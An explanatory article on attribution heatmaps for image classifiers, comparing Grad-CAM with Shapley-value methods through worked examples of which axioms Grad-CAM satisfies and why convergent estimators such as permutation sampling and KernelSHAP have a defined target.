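# Axiomatic and heuristic attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Shapley values and why convergence matters

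## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap, and what fair credit means

Attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by assigning each part of the input, or of a layer inside the network, a number for how much it contributed to that output. For a network that classifies images, the result is usually a heatmap, a coloured layer over the image that is warm where attribution is high and cool where it is low. Many papers call this a saliency map. If a model labels an X-ray "pneumonia", a doctor can use the heatmap to check whether the high attribution falls on the lungs or on a marker in the corner of the film.

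Attribution methods for images draw on two traditions. One developed within computer vision and consists of fast heuristics. The best known is Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The other borrows from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group should divide what its members have earned together. This tradition centers on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953.

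### Feature maps, gradients and pooling

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Each filter responds to one local pattern and produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. A layer with 512 filters has 512 feature maps, one per channel. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so the patterns grow more complex with depth, from edges and textures in early layers to object parts such as ears or wheels in late ones. The maps also shrink with depth. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the mid-2010s, the last convolutional layer's feature maps have only 14 by 14 locations, each corresponding to a patch of the photograph.

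The head is the part of the network between the explained layer and the class score. VGG-16 has a head of fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every location, so the spatial layout is lost. Some other networks have a much simpler head that replaces each feature map with its mean (global average pooling) and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those means.

Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at location $(i,j)$, let $Z$ be the number of locations, and let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$, before the final softmax step turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score changes when that one activation rises slightly and all the others stay fixed. Every standard software library can compute these gradients in a single backward pass through the network,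 because training already relies on gradients. A gradient is local, so a value of 0.5 means that raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the activation fell to zero.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues presented in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM works only on networks with the simple head. If $w^c_k$ is the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$, the score of such a network is

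$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

Nothing prevents us from adding up in a different order, first over channels and then over locations:

$$y^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}L^c_{\text{CAM}}(i,j),\qquad L^c_{\text{CAM}}(i,j)=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The inner sum is the CAM heatmap. Its values are an exact breakdown of the score, since their mean over all locations is the score itself. The only possible remainder is a constant bias term, and Zhou and colleagues set that to zero. (They also write the pooling step as a plain sum instead of a mean, so in their formulas the values add up to the score directly.)

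This exactness required changing some networks. To use CAM on AlexNet or VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with pooling and a new linear layer, then train the altered network further on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet challenge. Classification accuracy fell by one or two points in most cases. The heatmap also explains the altered network instead of the original.

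Grad-CAM avoids the surgery by using gradients where CAM used the weights $w^c_k$. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass the image through the network, choose a class $c$, and compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every activation in one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Average the gradients of each channel over all locations. This gives one weight per channel:
$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$
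3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative values to zero. The function that does the last of these, $\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, gives the method its final formula:
$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big).$$
4. Normalise the result, for instance by dividing by its largest value, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph by interpolation.

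For example, a small layer might have two 2×2 feature maps. Read row by row, the first map has activations 4, 0, 2, 0 and gradients 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4. The second has activations 0, 0, 0, 4 and gradients −0.1, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3. Each map's weight is its mean gradient, which is 0.5 for the first and −0.25 for the second. The weighted sum of the maps is 2, 0, 1, −1. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, and dividing by the maximum, 2, gives 1, 0, 0.5, 0. The heatmap is brightest at the top left and half as bright at the bottom left. Both locations on the right are dark, though the top one was neutral and the bottom one counted against the class.

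Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it offers the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail; maps from earlier layers are progressively worse. They apply ReLU to keep only the evidence for the class, since they expect negative locations to belong to other objects in the picture. Without ReLU, the maps sometimes highlight those objects too and localise less well. They describe the averaged gradient as a "partial linearization" of the head, which treats everything above the feature maps as a linear function with one slope per channel.

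This description is exact for the simple head. The gradient there is $w^c_k/Z$ at every location, so $\alpha^c_k=w^c_k/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues point out in a later version of the paper that normalisation removes the constant factor $1/Z$, so Grad-CAM reproduces the CAM map with its negative values set to zero. With any other head, the gradient can differ between locations, and averaging removes that difference. Much of the dispute over Grad-CAM's axioms starts from this averaging step.

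### What Grad-CAM is for, and who uses it

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted heatmaps that discriminate between classes, so that in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights only the cat. Earlier maps of raw pixel gradients looked nearly the same for both animals. The researchers also wanted a method that works on any CNN without changing its architecture or retraining it, including networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. Finally, the method had to need little computation. Occlusion, which covers patches of an image one at a time and records how the score drops, takes many runs of the network, whereas Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

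The Grad-CAM researchers tested localisation on ImageNet by drawing a box around the brightest region of each map. With one guess per image, the box or the label was wrong for 56.5% of images with Grad-CAM, 57.2% with CAM and 61.1% with pixel gradients. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM. They also compared the maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a refined pixel-gradient method. Even Grad-CAM's maps still disagreed a great deal with the occlusion maps.

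In the most persuasive demonstration, heatmaps showed that a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added images of male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. For a diagnosis like this, the map only has to highlight roughly the right place, and its values don't need to sum to any particular total.

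Ten years on, Grad-CAM remains the default in much of computer vision. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) describes it as the standard that later work set out to improve. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers that propose or analyse CAM-type methods, most of which differ in how they compute the channel weights. The clearest counts of its use come from medicine. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found 76 uses of an explanation method, of which 36 were Grad-CAM and 6 were SHAP, the best-known family of methods for estimating Shapley values. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found 31 studies that used Grad-CAM and 3 that used SHAP. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, found that Grad-CAM and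 its variants were the most common family across 32 studies of three-dimensional scans.

These numbers cover only studies that explain their models, and many studies do not. Only 47 of the 127 oral-cancer studies used any explanation method, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* counts 40 out of 213. Grad-CAM's lead over Shapley methods also varies by field. Across 305 cancer-imaging studies that explained a model after training, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* puts visual maps such as Grad-CAM at 53% and feature-relevance methods, which include SHAP, at 36%.

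Researchers have also applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches and have no feature maps in the CNN sense. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identified 175 papers that use Grad-CAM or a close relative on these models. Most do not fully specify how the method was adapted, so two heatmaps with the same name may come from different calculations.

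### Credit as a cooperative game

The game-theoretic approach first defines a correct division of credit, then looks for ways to compute it. A game has a set $N$ of $n$ players, which for a network are the parts of the image that receive credit. A value function $v$ maps every subset $S$ of players (a coalition) to the network's output when only those players are present.

When part of an image is removed, the network still needs input values in its place. These values are called the baseline, and they can be zeros, a blur, or patches from other images. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2022) defines $v(S)$ as the network's expected output when values from a "background" distribution replace the features not in $S$. $v(N)$ is then the output for the full image, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output for the baseline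 alone.

The baseline determines what the credits measure. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with an image search engine that rated two pictures of guitar players as similar. With no background image, the explanation highlighted the guitar. When they used the second-best search result, a picture of a guitar, as the background, the credit moved to the player, because the player was what made the best result a better match than the second-best. Researchers still disagree about which baseline is appropriate for a classifier.

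Given $v$, the marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the change in output when $i$ joins. It depends on who is there already. An ear may add little to the score for "cat" once the whiskers are in view. The Shapley value deals with this dependence by averaging over every order in which the players could arrive:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

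The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, and those who come after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways.

The case for using the Shapley value rather than another average is that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of four axioms.

- **Efficiency.** The credits add up to the output minus the baseline output: $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
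- **Dummy.** A player that never changes the output gets nothing: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- **Symmetry.** Players with the same effect get the same credit: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- **Linearity.** If an output is a weighted sum of two others, so are the credits: $\phi_i(av_1+bv_2)=a\,\phi_i(v_1)+b\,\phi_i(v_2)$.

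"Fair" in this literature means no more than conformity to rules like these. It has nothing to do with fairness between social groups.

Efficiency is also called completeness or conservation, and a dummy is also called a null player. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) calls the value function the "utility function."

### A game with three locations

Take three locations in a feature map, A, B and C, and a baseline output of 0. A alone yields a score of 2. B alone yields 0. A and B together yield 6, because the network responds strongly to the combination. C never adds anything to any coalition. The three can arrive in six orders:

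| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **4** | **2** | **0** |

The Shapley values are 4, 2 and 0. They add up to 6, the full score minus the baseline, as efficiency requires. C gets zero because it is a dummy.

We can see how symmetry and linearity work by splitting the game in two. In the first part, A earns 2 whenever it is present, and B and C contribute nothing. In the second, A and B earn 4 if both are present and nothing otherwise. Added together, the two parts reproduce every value of the original game. B and C are dummies in the first part, so by efficiency A gets the whole 2. In the second part, C is a dummy and A and B are interchangeable, so A and B must each get 2. By linearity, we add the results,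 which again gives 4, 2 and 0. The axioms determine these numbers without the averaging formula. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1963 that any game can be split this way into joint earnings, or "dividends", and that sharing each dividend equally among the players who produce it yields the Shapley values.

Simpler rules fail on this example because their credits don't add up to the score. A basic occlusion test credits each location with the drop in score when that location alone is removed. A gets 6 and B gets 4, a total of 10 for a score of 6, because both receive full credit for the 4 points they produce only together. If we instead credit each location with the score it produces by itself, A gets 2, B gets 0, and the other 4 points are left unassigned.

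In practice, anyone applying Shapley values must also choose the players. Cai describes SHAP as treating each pixel of the raw image as a player. To bring CAM methods into the same framework, Cai makes each location of the feature maps a player, with the activations of all channels at that location joining or leaving together. Hamilton and colleagues allow for superpixels (small regions of similar pixels), crops, or locations in a deep layer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP attributions over cells, glands or tissue regions. Whole channels can also be players, in which case the credit shows which pattern mattered rather than which location. Two methods that compute exact Shapley values for the same image can therefore produce different maps if they use different players.

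Computing Shapley values exactly is rarely possible. The formula needs the network's output for every coalition, and the 196 locations of VGG-16's last convolutional layer form $2^{196}$ coalitions, or about $10^{59}$. The usual alternative is to draw a random order, add the players one at a time, record what each adds, and average over many such orders. In the three-location game, A adds either 2 or 6 in a single order, with equal probability. The typical error of the average is about 0.2 after 100 orders and 0.02 after 10,000. This average converges, meaning that it approaches a defined value as the computation grows. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients in small steps between baseline and image, converges in the same sense to a value closely related to the Shapley value.

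If an attribution method estimates a quantity that is defined independently of the method, we can ask how large a heatmap's error is and reduce it with more computation. A heuristic such as Grad-CAM doesn't define what an accurate heatmap would be, so more computation can't make its heatmap more accurate.

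## Which axioms Grad-CAM satisfies and which it breaks

Once we fix the game, we can determine algebraically whether Grad-CAM satisfies the Shapley axioms. We use Cai's version, in which the players are the locations of the last feature map. An absent location has zero activation in every channel. The value $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ is the class score, before softmax, that the head computes from the locations in $S$.

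This game covers only the head, not the convolutional layers that turned pixels into activations, so it assigns credit to cells in a coarse grid rather than to individual pixels. Grad-CAM's final steps, ReLU and normalisation, have their own effects, so it is easier to begin with the weighted sum of feature maps that comes before them.

### The exact credit for a linear head

Suppose the head is a single fully connected layer. We can drop the class from the notation and number the locations $j=1,\dots,Z$. The layer has a separate weight $w^k_j$ for each channel $k$ at each location $j$, and a constant bias $b$:

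$$y=b+\sum_j\sum_k w^k_jA^k_j.$$

When only the locations in $S$ are present, the terms of all the others vanish, which leaves

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}c_j,\qquad c_j=\sum_k w^k_jA^k_j.$$

With a linear head, location $j$ adds $c_j$ to the score regardless of which locations are already present, so its average contribution over all orderings is also $c_j$. This exact Shapley credit is weight times activation, summed over the channels, and can be computed without sampling coalitions. The credits add up to $y-b$, the score minus the head's output for an empty map.

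Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, reach the same expression without game theory. They treat such a network as a feature extractor followed by a regression. In a regression $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain a single prediction completely. The gradient of a linear function is its weight, so one backward pass supplies everything we need to compute these products at every location. (HiResCAM, their alternative to Grad-CAM, plots exactly these products.)

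Grad-CAM starts from the same gradients and then averages them over locations. If $\bar w^k$ is the mean weight of channel $k$, the map before ReLU is $L_j=\sum_k\bar w^kA^k_j$, and its error at location $j$ is

$$L_j-c_j=\sum_k(\bar w^k-w^k_j)A^k_j.$$

The error is zero everywhere if the head gives each channel the same weight at all locations. If the weights vary and activations are positive, a channel adds too much credit at locations where its weight is below average and too little where its weight is above average.

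### One feature map, four heads

The smallest useful example has one channel and two locations. The activation is 4 on the left and 2 on the right, and there is no bias. The table shows the results of applying four different heads to this feature map.

| Head | Weights (left, right) | Score | Shapley values | Grad-CAM before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the left location | 3, 0 | 12 | 12, 0 | 6, 3 |
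| Weights the right location twice as much | 1, 2 | 8 | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Counts the right location against the class | 3, −1 | 10 | 12, −2 | 4, 2 |
| Takes the mean, then multiplies by 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 9 | 6, 3 | 6, 3 |

Suppose the left and right locations have activations of 4 and 2 and weights of 3 and 0. The score is 12, and all of it comes from the left location. The right location is a dummy, since removing it leaves the score unchanged. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1.5 and assigns 6 to the left and 3 to the right. This breaks the dummy axiom, because the right location should receive 0, and it breaks efficiency, because the credits add up to 9 instead of 12. Normalisation fixes neither problem. When scaled to a maximum of 1, Grad-CAM's map is 1 and 0.5, whereas the correct map is 1 and 0.

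With weights 1 and 2, each location adds 4 to the score whether or not the other is present, so symmetry requires equal credit. Grad-CAM again returns 6 and 3. It does satisfy a weaker form of symmetry, since swapping both the activations and the weights of the two locations also swaps their credits. But its credits depend on whether a contribution of 4 is 4 times 1 or 2 times 2, while a Shapley value depends only on the contribution.

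The weights 3 and −1 give the right location's credit the wrong sign. This location lowers the score from 12 to 10, yet it gets a credit of 2 and appears half as bright as the left. ReLU doesn't remove this credit, because ReLU acts after the averaging, when the value is already positive. Anyone looking at the heatmap would take the right location as evidence for the class.

The last head averages the activations and multiplies the mean by 3. The mean is 3, so the score is 9, and each activation has a gradient of 1.5. Grad-CAM's values of 6 and 3 now equal the Shapley values. Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap for two other networks, where it is wrong, so readers cannot tell from the heatmap alone whether it is right.

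With a single channel, Grad-CAM can only return a multiple of the feature map. After ReLU and normalisation, the map in the example above is therefore always either 1 and 0.5 or blank. With weights of 0 and 3, it is still 1 and 0.5, although the whole score comes from the right-hand location. With weights of 1 and −3, it is blank, although the left-hand location adds 4 to the score.

Real layers have hundreds of channels, so the combined map can take many shapes, but the restriction still applies to each channel's share. Draelos and Carin point out that this share keeps the relative magnitudes of the feature map and either keeps all its signs or flips them all. For example, a head might give a "blue" channel positive weight for "boat" low in the picture and negative weight high up, but Grad-CAM averages the two into one weight.

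For a linear head we can also say how far the total will be off. Summing the errors over all locations gives

$$\sum_jc_j-\sum_jL_j=Z\sum_k\operatorname{Cov}_j\big(w^k_j,A^k_j\big),$$

where the covariance runs across locations. Grad-CAM's total is too low if the head tends to weight channels most heavily where they are most active, and too high in the opposite case. For weights 3 and 0 the covariance is 1.5, and twice that is the missing 3. Covariances of opposite sign can cancel across channels, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual credits are correct. A variant that corrects only the total, as XGrad-CAM does, can still credit a dummy.

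Grad-CAM satisfies the dummy axiom at locations where every channel has zero activation, since these can't affect the score in this game and Grad-CAM gives them zero. It can violate the axiom only where channels respond to something the head doesn't use. This is an awkward failure because the marker in the corner of an X-ray may well excite some channels even in a model that ignores it.

### Heads with more than one layer

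A head with several fully connected layers is not linear, and a location's marginal contribution then depends on who is already present. Cai handles this case with a first-order Taylor expansion around the full feature map, which replaces the head by the linear function that has the same score and the same gradients at that point. If $g^k_j$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_j$, the marginal contribution of location $j$ becomes

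$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\approx\sum_kg^k_jA^k_j$$

for every coalition $S$. The Shapley credit of the approximated game is therefore gradient times activation, by the same argument as for the linear head. Grad-CAM puts the mean gradient $\bar g^k$ in place of $g^k_j$.

Grad-CAM departs from the Shapley value because it treats a nonlinear head as linear and averages the gradients. Cai defends the averaging by arguing that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while activations preserve the image's spatial structure more reliably. A map that relies more on activations may therefore keep more of the content. This is a reason to accept the error, but Grad-CAM still breaks the axioms.

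Curvature in the score function causes errors even when averaging the gradients does not. If the activations are again 4 and 2 and the score is the square of their mean, the full score is 9. The left location alone gives 4 and the right alone gives 1, so the Shapley values are 6 and 3. Both gradients equal 3, so averaging them changes nothing. Grad-CAM returns 12 and 6, which are in the right proportion but sum to 18, twice the full score.

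If the score is instead the mean capped at 1, either location alone is enough to reach the cap, so each should get 0.5. At the full feature map, small changes don't affect the score, so both gradients are zero and the heatmap is blank.

In practice, softmax acts much like the capped head when people compute Grad-CAM from the class probability instead of the raw score, because it flattens out near 1. Cai shows a photograph that ResNet-18 labels "axolotl" with probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The heatmap computed from that probability fails to highlight the animal, but the one computed from the raw score highlights it correctly.

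### The link to Integrated Gradients

Hamilton and colleagues state the condition under which Grad-CAM has a game-theoretic reading. In their Proposition 4.2, each location has a presence between 0 and 1 that multiplies its activations. Integrated Gradients integrates the gradient with respect to each location's presence as all the presences rise together from 0 to 1. The crudest approximation samples the gradient once, at full presence, where the chain rule gives $\sum_kg^k_jA^k_j$, the same product as before.

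If each channel's gradient is the same at all locations, replacing $g^k_j$ with its spatial mean changes nothing and gives the Grad-CAM formula. By the proposition, Grad-CAM equals one-sample Integrated Gradients only under this condition. When the gradients vary across locations, as they typically do, Grad-CAM does not approximate Integrated Gradients and violates the dummy axiom.

The "only if" applies to the method in general, since the two can agree by chance on a single image. This happens, for instance, when a channel has gradients 1, 2 and 3 at three locations and is active only at the middle one. Meeting the condition doesn't make Grad-CAM accurate either, because equal gradients remove the averaging error but only a linear head also removes the error from curvature. The squared head meets the condition, yet one sample gives 12 and 6 where the full procedure gives the correct 6 and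 3.

To show the dummy violation in an image model, Hamilton and colleagues constructed one that cannot use the left half of a picture. It is a visual search engine that compares a query image with a candidate. Its similarity function is

$$d(x,y)=\operatorname{sim}_{\cos}\big(\text{GAP}(x),\,\text{GAP}(y\odot M)\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the feature maps of the two images, GAP is global average pooling, and $\operatorname{sim}_{\cos}$ is the cosine of the angle between the pooled vectors. The mask $M$ multiplies the candidate's activations by 0 in the left half and by 1 in the right half. Every location on the left is then a dummy by construction, whatever the picture shows.

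By construction, the gradients are zero throughout the left half and, within each channel, equal throughout the right half. Each channel's mean gradient over the whole map is therefore half its right-hand value. Grad-CAM multiplies this halved weight by the activations on both sides, so an object on the left receives credit just as it would on the right. In the example Hamilton and colleagues print, Grad-CAM extends the positive credit from the right half into the left. A sampled Shapley estimate and Integrated Gradients, both computed on the same feature map, assign zero credit to the left half.

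In a constructed model, the correct answer is known by construction. A highlighted patch of background in an ordinary network could be an error of the method, or it could show that the model really uses the background. In this constructed model, it can only be an error. The construction proves that the violation can occur in an image model, but it doesn't show how often training produces heads that behave this way.

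The search engine also shows why equal gradients are not enough for efficiency. Without the mask, its gradients would be equal across locations. But cosine similarity doesn't change when we double all the pooled features, so the products of gradient and activation would cancel, and Grad-CAM's credits before ReLU would add up to zero however similar the two images were.

### What ReLU and normalisation change

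Linearity is the one axiom that the map before ReLU always satisfies. The gradient of a weighted sum of two scores is the weighted sum of their gradients, and both averaging over locations and multiplying by fixed feature maps preserve this. If $L(y)$ is the map for a score $y$, then $L(ay_1+by_2)=aL(y_1)+bL(y_2)$ for any head, linear or nonlinear.

In the preprint *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) looks for a common mathematical form for several attribution methods and shows that Grad-CAM's ReLU breaks linearity. If a score is multiplied by a negative number $\lambda$, a linear method must multiply its map by $\lambda$ too. ReLU cannot return a negative value, so the axiom fails wherever the original map was positive. Fanale therefore has to drop the ReLU to fit Grad-CAM into the common form.

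The loss matters when someone asks why a model preferred one class to another. Suppose the maps before ReLU have values of 6 and 3 at two locations for "cat", and −2 and 5 for "dog". By linearity, the map for the difference between the two scores is 8 and −2. Applying ReLU to each class first changes the "dog" map to 0 and 5, so subtracting the maps gives 6 and −2. The first location loses the 2 units of credit that came from counting against "dog".

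Cai uses the same linearity to relate heatmaps from probabilities to heatmaps from raw scores. Before ReLU, with $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$ and $L_c$ for its raw-score map,

$$L^{\text{prob}}_c=p_c\sum_{d\neq c}p_d\,(L_c-L_d).$$

The probability map subtracts the maps of the competing classes. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Cai finds that the raw-score map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer, but the probability map does not.

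ReLU also breaks the efficiency axiom. In a network with pooling, two locations may have exact credits of 6 and −2, which add up to the score of 4. ReLU changes these to 6 and 0, which add up to 6. It preserves the dummy and symmetry axioms because it maps zero to zero and equal values to equal values. But a viewer can no longer distinguish a location that did nothing from one that counted against the class, since both are dark.

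Some later variants apply ReLU to the gradients or to individual products before summing the channels. Cai argues from the Shapley reading that Grad-CAM is right to apply it after the sum, because a location's credit is the sum over its channels and only the sign of that sum shows whether the location helped. Cai also notes that some locations lower the score, which suggests treating the map before ReLU as the actual explanation.

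Normalisation then removes the scale. A pooling head with a weight of 3 and one with a weight of 0.03 give scores of 9 and 0.09 on our two-location map, but both produce a heatmap of 1 and 0.5. Weak evidence can therefore look as strong as strong evidence, and brightness can't be compared between images or classes. Some ways of scaling to the range from 0 to 1 also shift the lowest value to 0. Credits of 6 and 3 then become 1 and 0, so the location that supplied a third of the score goes dark.

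Users can avoid all of these losses by keeping the map from before ReLU. The averaging error is harder to undo because the finished map no longer contains the gradients that differed from the mean.

### The networks and layers where the violations vanish

Grad-CAM's map before ReLU gives exact Shapley values if four conditions hold: the network pools each feature map to its mean, a single linear layer follows, the score is taken before softmax, and the explained layer is directly before the pooling. Each channel then has the same weight at every location, as in CAM, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Hamilton and colleagues and Cai both state this agreement with Shapley values for classifiers with global average pooling. In the table, "can fail" means that the axiom fails for some heads and images.

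| Axiom | All four conditions, before ReLU | All four conditions, finished heatmap | Other heads, before ReLU | Other heads, finished heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | holds | lost | can fail | can fail |
| Dummy | holds | holds | can fail | can fail |
| Symmetry | holds | holds | can fail | can fail |
| Linearity | holds | lost | holds | lost |

Fanale's comparison of methods rates Grad-CAM less favourably, as failing efficiency, symmetry and dummy and partly satisfying linearity. Elsewhere in the preprint, Fanale writes that Grad-CAM satisfies no Shapley axiom. The ratings fit the general case above, but the claim that it satisfies none is too strong because it does not account for linearity before ReLU or for the networks with pooling.

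Fanale also equates the map before ReLU with a first-order Taylor expansion of the score, which makes Grad-CAM look more accurate than it is. For weights 3 and 0, the expansion gives the correct score of 12, but Grad-CAM's credits add up to 9. The two agree at every location only if averaging the gradients doesn't change the credit at any location.

The favourable case, an architecture that ends in pooling and one linear layer, is common. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. Cai adds ResNeXt, EfficientNet, MobileNet and Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that also pools before its classifier. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map in the standard versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, so Draelos and Carin had to use versions without the pooling for their own experiments.

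VGG-16 is the familiar exception because its pooling layer produces a 7 by 7 grid instead of a single mean. Its fully connected layers can weight each cell differently and respond to combinations of cells, so both kinds of error can occur. Draelos and Carin do not prove any guarantee for such heads, either for Grad-CAM or for their own method.

Draelos and Carin say that the methods coincide at the last convolutional layer. This is true in their notation, where that layer's output goes straight into the pooling, but Cai points out that real networks usually place a normalisation layer and a ReLU in between. The layer before the pooling is this ReLU in a ResNet, a similar smooth function in EfficientNet, and a normalisation layer in Swin Transformer. At the convolution's own output, the gradients differ between locations, because ReLU lets a gradient through only where its input is positive.

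Suppose the last convolution outputs 4 on the left and −2 on the right. The network's ReLU turns these into 4 and 0, and the head takes their mean and multiplies it by −3. The score is −6, all of it from the left. If we apply Grad-CAM to the ReLU's output, its values before its own ReLU are −6 and 0, which match each location's contribution exactly. If we apply it to the convolution's output, the gradients are −1.5 and 0, their mean is −0.75, and the values are −3 and 1.5. After Grad-CAM's ReLU, the right location is the brightest, although it contributed nothing to the score.

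In a full network, hundreds of other channels add to the map, and such an error may be small. But Cai describes both layers as typical choices for CAM methods, so if a study reports "Grad-CAM on ResNet-50" without naming the layer, readers can't tell whether the credits are exact.

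## The case for methods that converge to Shapley-type values

For most heads other than a single linear layer, Grad-CAM's values are neither Shapley values nor estimates of them. Critics such as Hamilton and colleagues prefer methods that have a target defined independently of the method. Such a method can converge, meaning that enough samples or integration steps bring its credits as close to the target as we like. If the method samples randomly, the probability that its credits are within any chosen distance of the target approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

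Credits can come from an exact formula, from an estimator that converges, or from a fixed rule with no target.

| Source of the credits | Example | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | Weight times activation, for a linear head | None, because the error is already zero |
| Estimator that converges | Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients | The error shrinks towards zero |
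| Fixed rule with no target | Grad-CAM on a head with several layers | None, because the rule gives the same map every time |

Grad-CAM's map before ReLU belongs in the first row if the network pools the explained feature maps and then applies one linear layer. For most other heads, it belongs in the last row. In both cases, repeated runs give the same map, so their agreement is not evidence that the map is accurate.

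### What a target makes possible

If a heatmap is meant to estimate Shapley values and assigns 3.6 to a location whose Shapley value is 4, it is 0.4 too low. We can calculate the same difference for Grad-CAM, but Selvaraju and colleagues never offered the method as an estimate of Shapley values, so its users can reasonably dismiss the difference.

A target also lets us compare methods that work in different ways. Permutation sampling averages over random orders and KernelSHAP fits a regression, yet both approach the same values when applied to the same game. If two implementations disagree by more than their sampling error, either one has a bug or they define the game differently. Grad-CAM and its variants have no common target, so when they disagree, no further calculation can show which map is right.

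Finally, these methods become more accurate with more computation, so someone auditing a single disputed diagnosis can get a better estimate by using a thousand times the usual computation on that image.

Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, argue that axiomatic guarantees give users valuable information about how a method behaves. They add that users should decide what they want a map to show, then check that the axioms fit this aim. Convergence alone can't settle the separate dispute over whether Shapley-type values fit it.

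### Permutation sampling

The most direct estimator, described earlier, averages each player's contribution over $M$ random orders of joining. Each order requires running the network after every player joins.

All $n!$ orders are equally likely, so each player's credit in a single order is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. The standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{M}},$$

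where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of player $i$'s contribution across orders. Reducing the error by a factor of 10 therefore takes 100 times as many orders. The size of $\sigma_i$ depends on how much the player interacts with others. With a linear head, $\sigma_i=0$ and one order gives the exact answer.

The credits satisfy efficiency in every order, because the successive changes in output add up to the full output minus the baseline output. They also satisfy the dummy axiom, since a dummy adds zero each time. But they can still be far from the Shapley values. In the earlier three-location game, the order A, B, C gives credits of 2, 4 and 0. The total of 6 is correct, but B's credit is twice its Shapley value.

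### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each network output only for the two players on either side of it in the order. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every output to estimate all the credits at once. It looks for credits that predict the value of each coalition as well as possible by simple addition. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, state the underlying fact, which goes back to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988. The Shapley values are the solution of a weighted regression:

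$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

subject to the constraint $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The weight function $w$ is the "kernel" in the method's name.

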